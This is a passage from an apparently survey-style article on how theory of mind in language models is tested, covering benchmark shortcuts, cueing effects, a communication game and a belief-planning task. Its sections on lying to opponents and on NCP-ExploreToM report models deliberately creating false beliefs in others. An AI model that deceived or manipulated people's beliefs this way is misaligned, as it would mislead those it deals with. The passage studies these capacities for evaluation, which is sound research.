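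Some benchmarks of this kind are also easy to pass without considering anyone's beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examined ExploreToM, where many questions ask which room something is in. One rule, to answer with the only room in the story or the one mentioned most prominently, covers 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of those. A second rule, to answer with the last container mentioned, is right on 72% of the rest. Together they score 87%, and a system can tell from the wording of the question which rule to apply.

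### One situation at five levels of cueing

Even a model that answers without such shortcuts gets a lot of help from the question, which identifies the person, the fact and the kind of mental state that matter. The following example removes this help in stages.

A community hall has an AI agent that handles its bookings and email. Priya is putting on a concert there on Saturday and has hired forty chairs. On Monday she agreed with the caretaker that the van delivering the chairs would come to the north door. On Thursday the lock on that door broke, so the caretaker closed the door and changed the delivery instructions in the booking file to the side gate. Priya has been travelling since Wednesday. The file's log shows she has not opened it since then, and nobody has written to her about the change.

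| Level | What the agent receives | What it must work out alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | "Which entrance does Priya think the van should use?" | What Priya was in a position to learn, and when |
| 2. Behaviour | "Which entrance will Priya give the driver?" | Also that the answer depends on what she believes, and what she will do because of it |
| 3. Judgement | "Priya sent the driver to the north door. Was that reasonable?" | Also that the fair standard is what she knew, and not what was true |
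| 4. Requested action | "Priya's chairs arrive on Saturday. Make sure the delivery goes smoothly." | That something is wrong, that the cause is Priya's outdated belief, and which message would correct it |
| 5. Unrelated task | "Priya needs an invoice for the hall. Please prepare it and send it to her." | All of this while doing something else, and whether it is worth raising |

At the fifth level, the agent has to open the booking file to find the price, so it sees the new delivery instructions. It passes if it tells Priya about the gate, for instance by adding a line to the email with the invoice. The researcher scores an answer at the first three levels and an action at the last two. The fifth level still contains a cue, because the request mentions Priya. If the caretaker asked for a list of the month's bookings instead, the agent would have to think of her by itself.

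Every level needs a true-belief control. Suppose the caretaker had emailed Priya on Thursday and she had replied to thank him. She would then expect the van at the side gate and send it there. It would therefore be unreasonable for her to send it to the north door, and she would need no warning.

A failure is easiest to interpret at the first level, which is one practical merit of cued tests. An agent that fails there has misjudged what Priya believes or misread the story. An agent that fails at the fifth level may have overlooked the change, never considered whether Priya knew about it, or realised that she did not know but decided that it should not get involved.

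### SimpleToM and the value of a reminder

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built *SimpleToM* to compare the first three levels. Each story has two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The stories avoid words such as "see", "notice" and "believe", so the model has to infer from what it knows about cans that Mary is unaware of the mould. It then answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying was reasonable, given that she did. Language models drafted 3,600 stories about ten kinds of hidden fact, including faults in second-hand goods and misconduct that nobody observed. The researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted.

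They tested 21 models and, for three of them, also measured the effect of a reminder. The reminder put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it before the question about behaviour or judgement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Behaviour, with reminder | Judgement | Judgement, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
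| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | – | 40.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | – | 65.8 | – |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | – | 59.5 | – |

All six models nearly always recognised that the character was unaware, but they were much less reliable when they had to apply that knowledge. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama-3.1-405B scored 10% on judgement, so it must have made a consistent mistake. It nearly always called the purchase unreasonable, which would have been correct if Mary had known about the mould. People were more consistent across the three kinds of question.

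Reminding the models of their own answer to a question about whether a particular person knew a particular fact raised behaviour scores by 30 to 33 percentage points. The reminder gave them no new information about the story. Vaguer prompts helped much less. An instruction to consider the mental states of everyone involved changed the scores by between −2 and +6 points. Asking the models to think step by step raised two of the three scores, by 10 and 13 points, and slightly lowered the third.

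The reminder contains both a question and an answer, and either could cause the improvement. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) separated their effects in *Jev-ToM*, a study of a system called Jev, which chooses from a list of answers and gives each a probability. Most of Jev's gain on later questions came from seeing the related mental-state question. The effect of adding a predicted answer varied by task. This is fairly direct evidence that a question can improve performance by drawing attention to a mental state, even without supplying its content.

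All these figures share a weakness, because the character is unaware in every SimpleToM story. The correct answers are always that she does not know, that she will act as if nothing were wrong, and that this was reasonable. A model that always chose the negative answer, "no" to the first question and "not reasonable" to the third, would score 100% on mental states and 0% on judgement. Several models come close to this. A preference for negative answers cannot fully explain their scores, since a reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%, but it may exaggerate the gap between the two scores. The behaviour question is less vulnerable to this preference because both of its options describe an action.

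Newer studies still find this gap. *CogRSI* (2026), a study of reasoning strategies from November, reports 78.0% for behaviour and 58.9% for judgement when the model reasoned step by step. In Chung and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost model, correctly answered 85.1% of BigToM questions but only 49.7% of SimpleToM questions, averaged over the three kinds of question. *DialToM* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared how well 14 models inferred a speaker's mental state from a dialogue with how well they used such states to forecast where the dialogue would go. The two differed significantly in every model and all three kinds of dialogue. The gap was narrowest in Gemini 3 Pro, the model that forecast best, so stronger models may be closing it.

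### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena and colleagues studied why models fail to use what they recognise. They call a question explicit if it asks for a mental state and applied if the model has to use a mental state to predict or evaluate behaviour. Both kinds test literal theory of mind, which means correctly predicting or reporting another agent's states or behaviour when asked. Their measure is the difference in accuracy:

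gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of mental-state questions correctly, but it predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged behaviour correctly 26.2% of the time. The average of the two behaviour scores, its applied score, is about 27.5%, which leaves a gap of 71.9 points. The gap has to be read alongside the mental-state and applied scores, because a model that is bad at both kinds of question has a gap near zero.

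The gap also depends on the benchmark and on how researchers determine the model's answer. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the three models in the study had gaps between −0.8 and 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows mental states through five successive scenes, one model did better on the applied questions. Gu and colleagues had tested Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM too, and it scored 88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. They asked the model to pick an option, whereas Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option and took the most probable one as its answer. With the same model and stories, the difference between recognising a mental state and predicting behaviour is about 50 points by the first method and 70 by the second.

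Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that the model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction. The latent-competence hypothesis is that the model has the relevant knowledge but does not reliably use it. If the second hypothesis is correct, the right kind of help should lead the model to use that knowledge, so they tried several kinds.

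A reminder like the one Gu and colleagues used raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Training the model during the test, through small, temporary adjustments to some added weights after it sees an answered example, raised the score to 37.1% alone and 69.7% with the reminder. Showing the model the answered example without any training gave a score of 66.0%.

These gains are some evidence that the model has an ability it doesn't use without help, but they aren't conclusive. An answered example may teach the model something, or just show it which sort of answer is wanted. The second seems more likely for Llama, because the example that improved its behaviour predictions lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had learned to apply mental states more generally should have improved on both.

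The reminder is better evidence because it adds no facts, but it still makes the task easier. To predict that Mary will pay for the crisps, a model has to recognise that it matters whether she knows about the mould, work out whether she does, and infer what she will do. The reminder supplies the first step and repeats the result of the second, so success with it shows that the model can do the third. If the model cannot do the first step unaided, the reminder has compensated for that inability and has not revealed an ability the model was failing to use.

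A model's failure to improve with help also doesn't prove that it lacks a capacity, because another kind of help might have worked. On DynToM, the researchers gave the models a table of the characters' correct mental states in every scene. Overall accuracy still reached only 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B, compared with about 14% for guessing. A lack of information about mental states cannot explain these errors. The models may be unable to reason about how the states change, or they may have been poor at using a table in that format.

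All three models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way. Gu and colleagues found both the gap and the benefit of a reminder in much larger models from 2024, but those models are now old too.

### Deciding whether to think about minds

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Mind Your Theory* that theory of mind involves two steps, and that AI research had mostly neglected the first. An agent must decide whether a situation calls for reasoning about minds, and how deeply. It must then reason correctly at that depth. They number the depths from −1, for an agent that considers only its own choices. At depth 0 it also models its partner's behaviour, and at depth 1 it considers what its partner believes about it. If X is the prompt, Y the answer and k the depth,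 the first step chooses k, and the second works out

P(Y | do(DoM(k)), X),

the probability of each answer once the agent has fixed its depth of mentalising (DoM) at k.

An agent can make three kinds of error: reasoning about other minds when it doesn't need to, failing to do so when it should, and doing so when it should but reasoning badly. The first matters because thinking about other minds takes effort and can mislead. People who cooperate can often rely on shared norms instead, and someone who searches a colleague's friendly message for hidden motives may find malice where there is none. In the example of the hall, an agent makes the second error if it never considers whether Priya has heard about the gate, and the third if it considers this but wrongly concludes that she must have.

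A direct question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" largely removes the first step, which is working out that the task requires reasoning about minds and how many levels to consider. Wagner and colleagues tested whether models could identify the order of belief each question required, using FANToM and Hi-ToM, a benchmark of deeply nested beliefs. GPT-3.5 struggled, GPT-4o-mini did well and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are difficult mainly because of the reasoning, which they regard as a problem of logic.

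The experiment supports their claim about the benchmarks, because a model could hardly name the order of belief so accurately if the question did not reveal it. But it shows little about whether GPT-4o would choose the right order unprompted, since asking which order of belief a problem requires already indicates that beliefs are involved.

An example from SimpleToM is closer to a failure of the first step. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step and asked whether the neighbour would offer to help or would keep away and call animal control. The model chose animal control. Its reasoning trace mentions the snake, the neighbour and the danger, but not whether the neighbour could know what is in the toolbox. The trace may not faithfully record how the model reached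 its answer, but the large effect of reminders is also consistent with a failure of the first step. Such a failure doesn't fully explain the results for judgements. Even with the reminder, Llama-3.1-405B called three out of four reasonable actions unreasonable, so it must also have gone wrong after the first step, or have taken "reasonable" to mean something else.

### What the word "thinks" does

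Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found that a cue, which Saxena, Gu and Wagner and their colleagues all treat as help, can also push a model towards a particular answer, right or wrong. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, they tested 17 open-weight models on 12 stories of the Sally–Anne type. In one, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, with or without Ed seeing. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Ed goes to get the keys from the…" or "Ed thinks the keys are in the…". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "hall" and "study" and took the more probable word as its answer. They also varied the order in which the story mentions the two places, which made 192 versions in all.

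Both endings have the same correct answer, so the word "thinks" should make no difference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four OLMo 2 models at the end of their initial training, with sizes in billions of parameters. OLMo 2 is a family of models whose training data is public.

| Size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
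|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

In the model with 13 billion parameters, the cue "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 54% to 94% but lowered it on the true-belief controls from 90% to 19%. After reading that Ed watched Seana move the keys to the study, the model usually completed "Ed thinks the keys are in the" with "hall" instead of "study". A researcher who used only false-belief stories would miss these errors and conclude that the cue had brought out a hidden ability. Averaged over both kinds of story, the cue lowered this model's accuracy from 72% to 56%, and that of the largest model from 79% to 67%.

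The "goes to get" ending needs a control too. With that ending, the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in every true-belief case but in almost no false-belief cases. A system that always named the object's present location would score about the same.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer an explanation based on how people ordinarily use "thinks". A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the shop will usually say that Alex *knows* it, so saying that Alex *thinks* it suggests that Alex may be wrong. A model trained on a lot of text could learn to expect a mistake after "thinks", and a plot that resembles many false-belief stories would strengthen that expectation. The researchers searched OLMo 2's training data and did not find the test stories themselves. People seem to respond to "thinks" similarly, though much less strongly. This resembles the case of older children who fail true-belief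 controls, apparently because the question makes them suspect a trick.

Across the 17 models, further training to follow instructions weakened the pattern somewhat, while further training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it and made models worse at handling false beliefs when the word "thinks" was absent. Both kinds of training raised overall accuracy, so an average score would have hidden these changes.

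To find out whether the word itself was responsible, the researchers intervened inside the instruction-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers recorded these vectors at the end of each story in pairs that differed only in the final sentence, then subtracted the "goes to get" vector from the "thinks" vector. They call the average of these differences the think vector. They then added it to the model's internal state, or subtracted it, while the model read a story not used in the calculation.

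Adding the vector in the middle layers to a "goes to get" story had much the same effect as writing "thinks", making the model better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and subtracting it from true-belief stories that contained "thinks" improved the answers. Contrary to this pattern, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it was already performing near its best and the addition disrupted it.

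The think vector therefore causally affects the model's answers, at least in this model and for this pair of verbs. But it does not represent Ed's belief, because the researchers calculated it from a difference in wording that is the same whether Ed is right or wrong, and adding it moves the answer towards the old location in both cases.

A reminder that asks whether Mary is aware of the mould may lead a model to consider what she knows, or it may only make "she doesn't know" more likely to shape the next answer. Either effect would raise the score in SimpleToM. Researchers could separate the two by adding stories in which Mary has opened the can and seen the mould. In those stories, a model that had begun to reason about her knowledge would predict that she reports the mould.

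## Scoring what a single agent does instead of what it says

The models that read about Mary and the mouldy crisps answered questions about a character in a story. An AI agent also has to decide what to do, such as whether to warn her. Two recent tests score a model on decisions like this. In one, the model decides whether to spend points on sharing information with a teammate. In the other, it moves objects and people until a character holds a particular belief.

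### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests language models with a text game for two teams. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. The game takes place in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. Anyone in the room sees everything that happens there. Players outside learn who enters and leaves, but not what happens to the objects.

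After a series of events, the experimenter announces which player must name the contents of which container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can ask or tell any player what a container holds, or it can pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing. Messages are private, and players may lie.

In one scenario, all four players start in the room. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a stapler in the bag. The experimenter announces that B will have to say what is in the bag. B will say "apple" and score nothing unless the model tells B about the stapler, which loses the team half a point. If told, B answers correctly and the team gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so telling B is correct. If D had left the apple alone, B would have been right without help, and telling B would have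 cut the team's gain from 1 point to 0.5. A model that always shares what it knows therefore does badly on the true-belief controls.

The scenarios test four components, each of which contrasts cases that need different actions.

| Component | Who must answer | When to pass | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self knowledge | The model | It stayed in the room and saw the final contents | It left while others stayed, so it should ask B |
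| Teammate knowledge | B | B stayed and saw the final contents | B left and the contents changed, so the model should tell B |
| True or false belief | B | B left, but the container holds what B last saw there | B left and the contents changed, so the model should tell B |
| Teammate or opponent | Anyone | An opponent must answer (lying also counts as correct if the model knows the contents) | The model or B needs information that the other has |

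Ackerman balanced each component so that always choosing the same plausible action would score 50%. The study tested 28 models on 26 scenarios. Each model saw every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers, and was given the full rules at the start each time. Ten people from online groups about AI alignment played each scenario once and did well on all four components. Ackerman suspects that they were more intelligent and attentive than average, so matching them is a fairly demanding standard, though an imprecise one with only ten people.

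The game is also unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Ackerman searched for twelve distinctive phrases from the prompts in four public collections of training text, which total about 4.6 trillion tokens (word pieces), and found few or no matches for most of them. The companies' private training data could still contain similar games.

### Results with and without a reasoning trace

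In the harder version, where models had to give their action immediately without writing a reasoning trace, those older than GPT-5 (released in August 2025) generally did no better than chance on any component. The cut-off is approximate, since Claude Sonnet 4, released a few months earlier, scored 76.7% on teammate knowledge. The best of the newer models did as well as people, or better, on the components about other players, but none did much better than chance on self knowledge.

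With a reasoning trace, even older models did well on the components about others, and the best recent models were nearly perfect on all four.

The table gives the percentage of correct actions for two newer models without a reasoning trace. For the "States listed" columns, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and left the rules and costs unchanged.

| Component | GPT-5.2-chat, story | GPT-5.2-chat, states listed | Claude Opus 4.6, story | Claude Opus 4.6, states listed |
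|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self knowledge | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Teammate knowledge | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| True or false belief | 98.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Teammate or opponent | 78.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 80.0 |

The two models have the same score on teammate knowledge, but they probably reached it differently. The rule "tell B whenever B has left the room" is always right on teammate knowledge, where B has left in exactly the cases that call for a message, but it is right only half the time on true or false belief, where B has always left. Claude Opus 4.6's pair of scores, 98.3% and 60.0%, is close to what this rule would produce, while GPT-5.2-chat's is not. In one scenario, C put an orange in the bag in front of B, who then left, and nobody touched the bag again. Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange. With one, it noted that B had seen the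 orange go in, and passed. Ackerman found that across models, reasoning helped most in cases like this, where the model had to withhold a pointless or harmful message.

The list of states made the task easy for these two models, so they can turn information about who knows what into a sensible action. Their errors with the story must come mainly from not working out the states, or not doing so unprompted. The list did not consistently help the seven weakest models that were still available, whose average on teammate knowledge rose only from 44.0% to 51.7%. Yet when Ackerman kept the story and asked them directly whether B knew for certain what the container held, they were right 86.4% of the time. They could report B's ignorance but did not act on it, a failure that a questionnaire would have missed.

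### Why extra changes of belief matter

A model might still do well by associating certain kinds of story with certain actions. To test this, Ackerman varied the number of events separately from the number of changes in what the players knew or believed. One set of scenarios had more events than the originals but no more of these changes. Another had more changes than a comparison set with the same number of events. For example, someone might take an object out of the bag while B is away, which makes B's belief false, and later put it back, which makes the belief true again.

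For models without a reasoning trace, extra events had small and inconsistent effects, but extra changes of belief lowered scores on the components about other players. This makes more sense if a model keeps some record of what B believes and has to update it after each relevant event, because only the extra changes of belief require more updates. If long stories had just confused the models, extra events should have lowered scores too. Ackerman compares the pattern to the limited capacity of human working memory.

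Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, had already separated these two sources of difficulty. They define the complexity of a problem as

T(target) + τ × ΣT(other),

where T(target) is the number of changes to whatever the question is about, and ΣT(other) is the number of changes to everything else. The factor τ discounts changes that a model only has to recognise as irrelevant. In these terms, Ackerman's results without a reasoning trace suggest a τ close to zero. Models that wrote a reasoning trace were affected by irrelevant events too, apparently because the extra detail gave them more opportunities to talk themselves into a mistake.

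However, the target in this formula can be either an object's location or someone's belief about it, and Ackerman's load test has a similar ambiguity. When someone takes an object out of the bag and puts it back, the bag's contents and the accuracy of B's belief both change twice. A model that made more mistakes might have lost track of the bag's contents rather than B's belief.

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model convert each story into a list of formal actions. An ordinary program then carried out the actions and recorded the state of the world after each one. On MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people's beliefs and goals in a household, GPT-4o scored 61.4% when it reasoned step by step from the story, 77.4% with the list of actions, and 88.3% with the program's record. People scored 82.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude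 that question-and-answer benchmarks like this one mostly test whether a model can follow events.

Their evidence does not completely separate tracking events from tracking beliefs either, because the program also recorded which objects each character had seen, which is part of tracking beliefs. A better test for Ackerman's game would keep the movements of the objects identical and vary only when B is in the room. If scores still fell as B's belief changed more often, difficulty in following the objects could not explain the drop.

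### Recognising one's own ignorance

In one self-knowledge scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the model leaves while the other three players stay. The experimenter announces that the model will have to say what is in the box. Someone may have changed the contents while the model was away, so Ackerman counts asking B as correct. GPT-5 passed its turn when it had to act immediately, but asked B when it could reason first. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored exactly 50% on the self-knowledge scenarios, the same as a model that always passed its turn.

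Passing can be reasonable, though. Let q be the probability that someone changed the contents while the model was out. If B is truthful, asking earns the team a certain 0.5 points, while passing and saying "apple" earns 1 − q on average. Asking is therefore better only if q is greater than 0.5, and the rules don't specify how often players move things. A player could know that the apple might be gone and still pass. In one reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 made much the same calculation and then passed.

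Two of Ackerman's controls suggest that betting isn't the whole explanation. In one, the experimenter asked whether the model knew for certain what the container held, with no points depending on the answer. The more capable models were right only 61.5% of the time, and the weakest models 73.8%. In the other, a list of states replaced the story and the scoring stayed the same, but GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 asked B every time they should have. This second result is less conclusive than it looks, because the list stated either that the model knew the contents or that it had seen them before leaving, with a reminder that things can happen while it is away.

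The reasoning traces suggest another cause. In one, DeepSeek-R1 quoted the rule that players are not told what happens to objects while they are out of the room, then argued that nothing more had happened because the story mentioned no further events. That assumption is usually safe for a reader of ordinary fiction, but not for a player in this game. Ackerman also found that models did worse when their traces referred to the player as "you" and better when they used "I", although very frequent use of "I" was associated with the model repeatedly claiming to know the answer. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the models read the story as outsiders and forgot that the rules also limited what they themselves could see. AI agents may often make the same mistake, for example by reading a booking file in the morning and assuming in the afternoon that it hasn't changed.

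Children also seem to find this difficult. Ackerman cites research in which children showed a similar ability only after age six, later than they passed the standard false-belief task.

The contrast between knowing about others and knowing about oneself may be partly specific to this game, because in a different game a strong model failed to allow for another player's ignorance. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model each choose one word from a list of four, without communicating, and scored whether they chose the same one. Each copy had a profession, and the prompt stated exactly who knew what. For a baker and a sailor, the words might be "bread", "anchor", "salt" (which suits both) and "house" (which suits neither). Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always made the expected choice when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did,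 the expected choice was the unrelated word, and the model struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of these failures occurred because at least one player chose a word linked to its own profession, as if the other player could know what that was.

### Lying to opponents

When an opponent has to answer, the model can give up half a point to tell a lie that could make the other team lose a whole point. Lying is worthwhile only if the opponent has the right answer. If the opponent is already mistaken, a lie wastes half a point and the model should pass. Ackerman counts a model as strategically deceptive when it lies in the first case and passes in the second, so a model that lies to every opponent does not score well.

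Models with a reasoning trace lied more often and at better moments. In one scenario, C had seen an apple go into the bag and then left. GPT-5-chat passed when it had to act immediately. When allowed to write out its reasoning, it worked out that C would answer correctly and told C that the bag held a brick. The newest models in the study, from Anthropic's 4.6 series, OpenAI's 5.4 series and Google's 3.1 series, lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that character training may be responsible. A model that rarely lies may therefore still be able to work out what an opponent believes. Because the rules explicitly allow lying, these results also don't show whether a model would think of lying if nobody had mentioned it.

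### How much the rules give away

No one asks the model about beliefs when it chooses its action, but the game has plenty of cues that they matter. The rules explain when players are unaware of events, the experimenter announces who will need which fact, and two of the three actions are ways to share information. In the community hall example, this would be like telling the agent that Priya is about to direct the van, that everyone loses if she gets it wrong, and that it may message her for a small fee. The agent would still have to work out whether Priya was mistaken, but it would not have to notice on its own, while preparing an invoice, that her mistake might matter.

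By the behavioural standard, GPT-5.2-chat adapts its messages correctly to what a teammate believes in this game, even without a reasoning trace. Claude Opus 4.6 does so reliably only when it can reason first. One game with three containers is a narrow basis for a more general claim, but Ackerman found similar results when different sequences of events produced the same combinations of knowledge and belief. Models without a reasoning trace averaged 67% to 70% on teammate knowledge in all three sets of scenarios tested.

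The load effect and the pattern of lies are the most useful evidence for the causal-model standard, since both suggest that the models use an intermediate estimate of what someone believes. But a rule such as "tell B if the container no longer holds what B last saw in it" would also give the right action in the scenarios about B's beliefs, and it would require more updates when the contents change more often. The study does not meet the internal-variable standard because Ackerman did not examine the models' internal states.

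### Creating a belief through action

In Ackerman's game, a model changes a belief by sending a message. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could change a person's belief without saying anything to that person. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM (short for "non-conversational planning"), gives the model a set of goals and a small simulated world. It is based on ExploreToM, but the two simple rules that answer most of that benchmark's questions don't work here, because the model has to produce a sequence of actions.

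The model can move itself and other characters into or out of rooms, move objects between rooms, put them in containers or take them out, and change properties such as a laptop's battery charge. It must be in the same room as an object to handle it. Characters always go where the model sends them. They see everything that happens in their room but cannot see into containers, and they believe only what they have seen.

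Suppose the goals are for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop to be in reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The model should take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop before Olivia leaves, she will know the laptop is no longer in the break room, and the plan fails.

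Some goals require a true belief and others a false one. Goals can also be second order, such as making Liam believe that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. Each of the 600 tasks combined up to three such goals and was set in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base or a wedding reception. The required belief was false in 440 of the tasks.

The researchers recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each had to pass two practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and then did 15 of the 600 tasks. People had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so participants in the main study dragged characters and objects around a map. The models worked in text throughout, so they lacked the convenient interface that people had.

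GPT-5 solved about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human group. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The figures for true beliefs are derived from the published variances and differences.

| | False-belief tasks | True-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 87.5 |
| People | 54.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 76.9 |
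| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 85.6 |

GPT-5's lead over people comes entirely from the false-belief tasks. The two small Haiku models solved most true-belief tasks but almost no false-belief ones. A model can solve a true-belief task without considering anyone's belief. For example, to make Olivia correctly believe that the laptop is in the break room, it only has to put Olivia and the laptop there.

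False-belief tasks exclude that shortcut, but they also need more planning. The model has to show Olivia one state of affairs, take her away and then change it. The extra planning, rather than difficulty with beliefs, may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of task. Pass rates also fell as the researchers combined more goals, although GPT-5 solved roughly 60% of the additional false-belief tasks with four or five goals.

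Slater and colleagues find it modestly reassuring that models are worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, since a manipulative agent would need to create false ones. The reassurance is weakest for the most capable model, GPT-5, whose gap between the two is 8 percentage points, compared with 35 for people and 41 for Claude Opus 4.1. The test measures whether a model can deceive when given that goal, not whether it would choose to.

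### Differences between settings

The researchers also report that GPT-5 was less robust than people to changes in setting. Across the five settings, its pass rate had a variance of 0.0022, compared with 0.0001 for people, or standard deviations of about 5 percentage points and 1 point.

There is only thin evidence that GPT-5 in particular is less consistent across settings than people. If the tasks were divided evenly, each setting had 120, and chance alone would make pass rates vary by about 3.5 points for GPT-5 and 4.4 points for people. People's results were therefore steadier than repeated testing would be expected to produce. GPT-5 varied more on true-belief tasks, by about 10 points, but there were only about 32 of these per setting. The setting probably does affect models, since across all of them, and including a question-and-answer version of the tasks, success was somewhat more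 likely in the hotel and less likely at the wedding reception than in the government building.

### What a stated belief goal leaves to the agent

NCP-ExploreToM gives the model more cues than Ackerman's game does. Its goals name the person, the fact and the belief, so the model never has to decide whether somebody's mental state matters. In the community hall example, the agent would be told to make Priya believe that the van should use the side gate. It would have to find a way to do that, but it wouldn't have to notice the problem itself.

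Judged by its behaviour, GPT-5 can bring about specified beliefs in a world where people believe what they see, infer nothing more and go wherever they are told. Real colleagues might guess that a laptop has been moved, or refuse to leave the room. GPT-5's success in the question version also poorly predicted its success in this version, so a high score on a written test would not have shown whether it could bring about those beliefs by acting.

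Under the causal-model standard, the test has the advantage that a model must work backwards from a belief to events that would cause it, which is harder to do with associations learned from stories about what people think. But a model can still produce most single false beliefs about location with one recipe: show the person the object where they are meant to think it is, send them away, then move it. The instructions for the human participants included this recipe as a worked example. Tasks with several goals are better evidence because one character may see what the model is arranging for another, in which case the model must adapt the recipe. A model that handles such conflicts must keep the characters' views separate in some way. Because the researchers recorded only the model's actions, the study cannot show whether it does this by storing a belief for each person or by keeping a log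 of who was in which room.

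## Games that test whether an agent adapts to its partner

The characters in NCP-ExploreToM follow rules that the model knows in advance, but an agent must work out a real partner's habits and plans while interacting with them. Researchers test this ability with simple games, most of them repeated many times, in which the best move depends on what the other player will do.

### Predicting a partner and playing well against one

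Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because they test whether a model can predict other agents' behaviour but not whether it acts on its predictions. A person who can predict a friend's behaviour normally uses that prediction when deciding what to do. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume the same of a language model, and therefore measure the two abilities separately.

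Literal theory of mind concerns the predictions. Over T rounds, the loss is

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T)),

where a₁ to a_T are the partner's actual moves and â₁ to â_T are the model's predictions of them. The function φ converts moves into whatever the researcher wants to compare, such as the intentions behind them, and D measures how far apart the results are. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

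Functional theory of mind concerns the model's own moves. The measure is regret, which is how many points the model loses by not playing the best strategy against this particular partner:

Δ = Σ (r*_t − r_t), summed over rounds 1 to T.

Here r_t is what the model earns in round t, and r*_t is what the best strategy would have earned.

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays Rock, the best strategy is to play Paper every time, which scores 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, and so averages 0. Random play therefore has a regret of about 1 point per round.

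Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of this game against a partner that always repeated the same move. LLAMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971 per round, about the same as random play. The table compares it with other models and with a "tabular" learner, a short program that keeps a running estimate of the points each move earns. The last column shows what the regret would have been if the player always chose the best reply to its own prediction.

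| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.971 | 0.048 |
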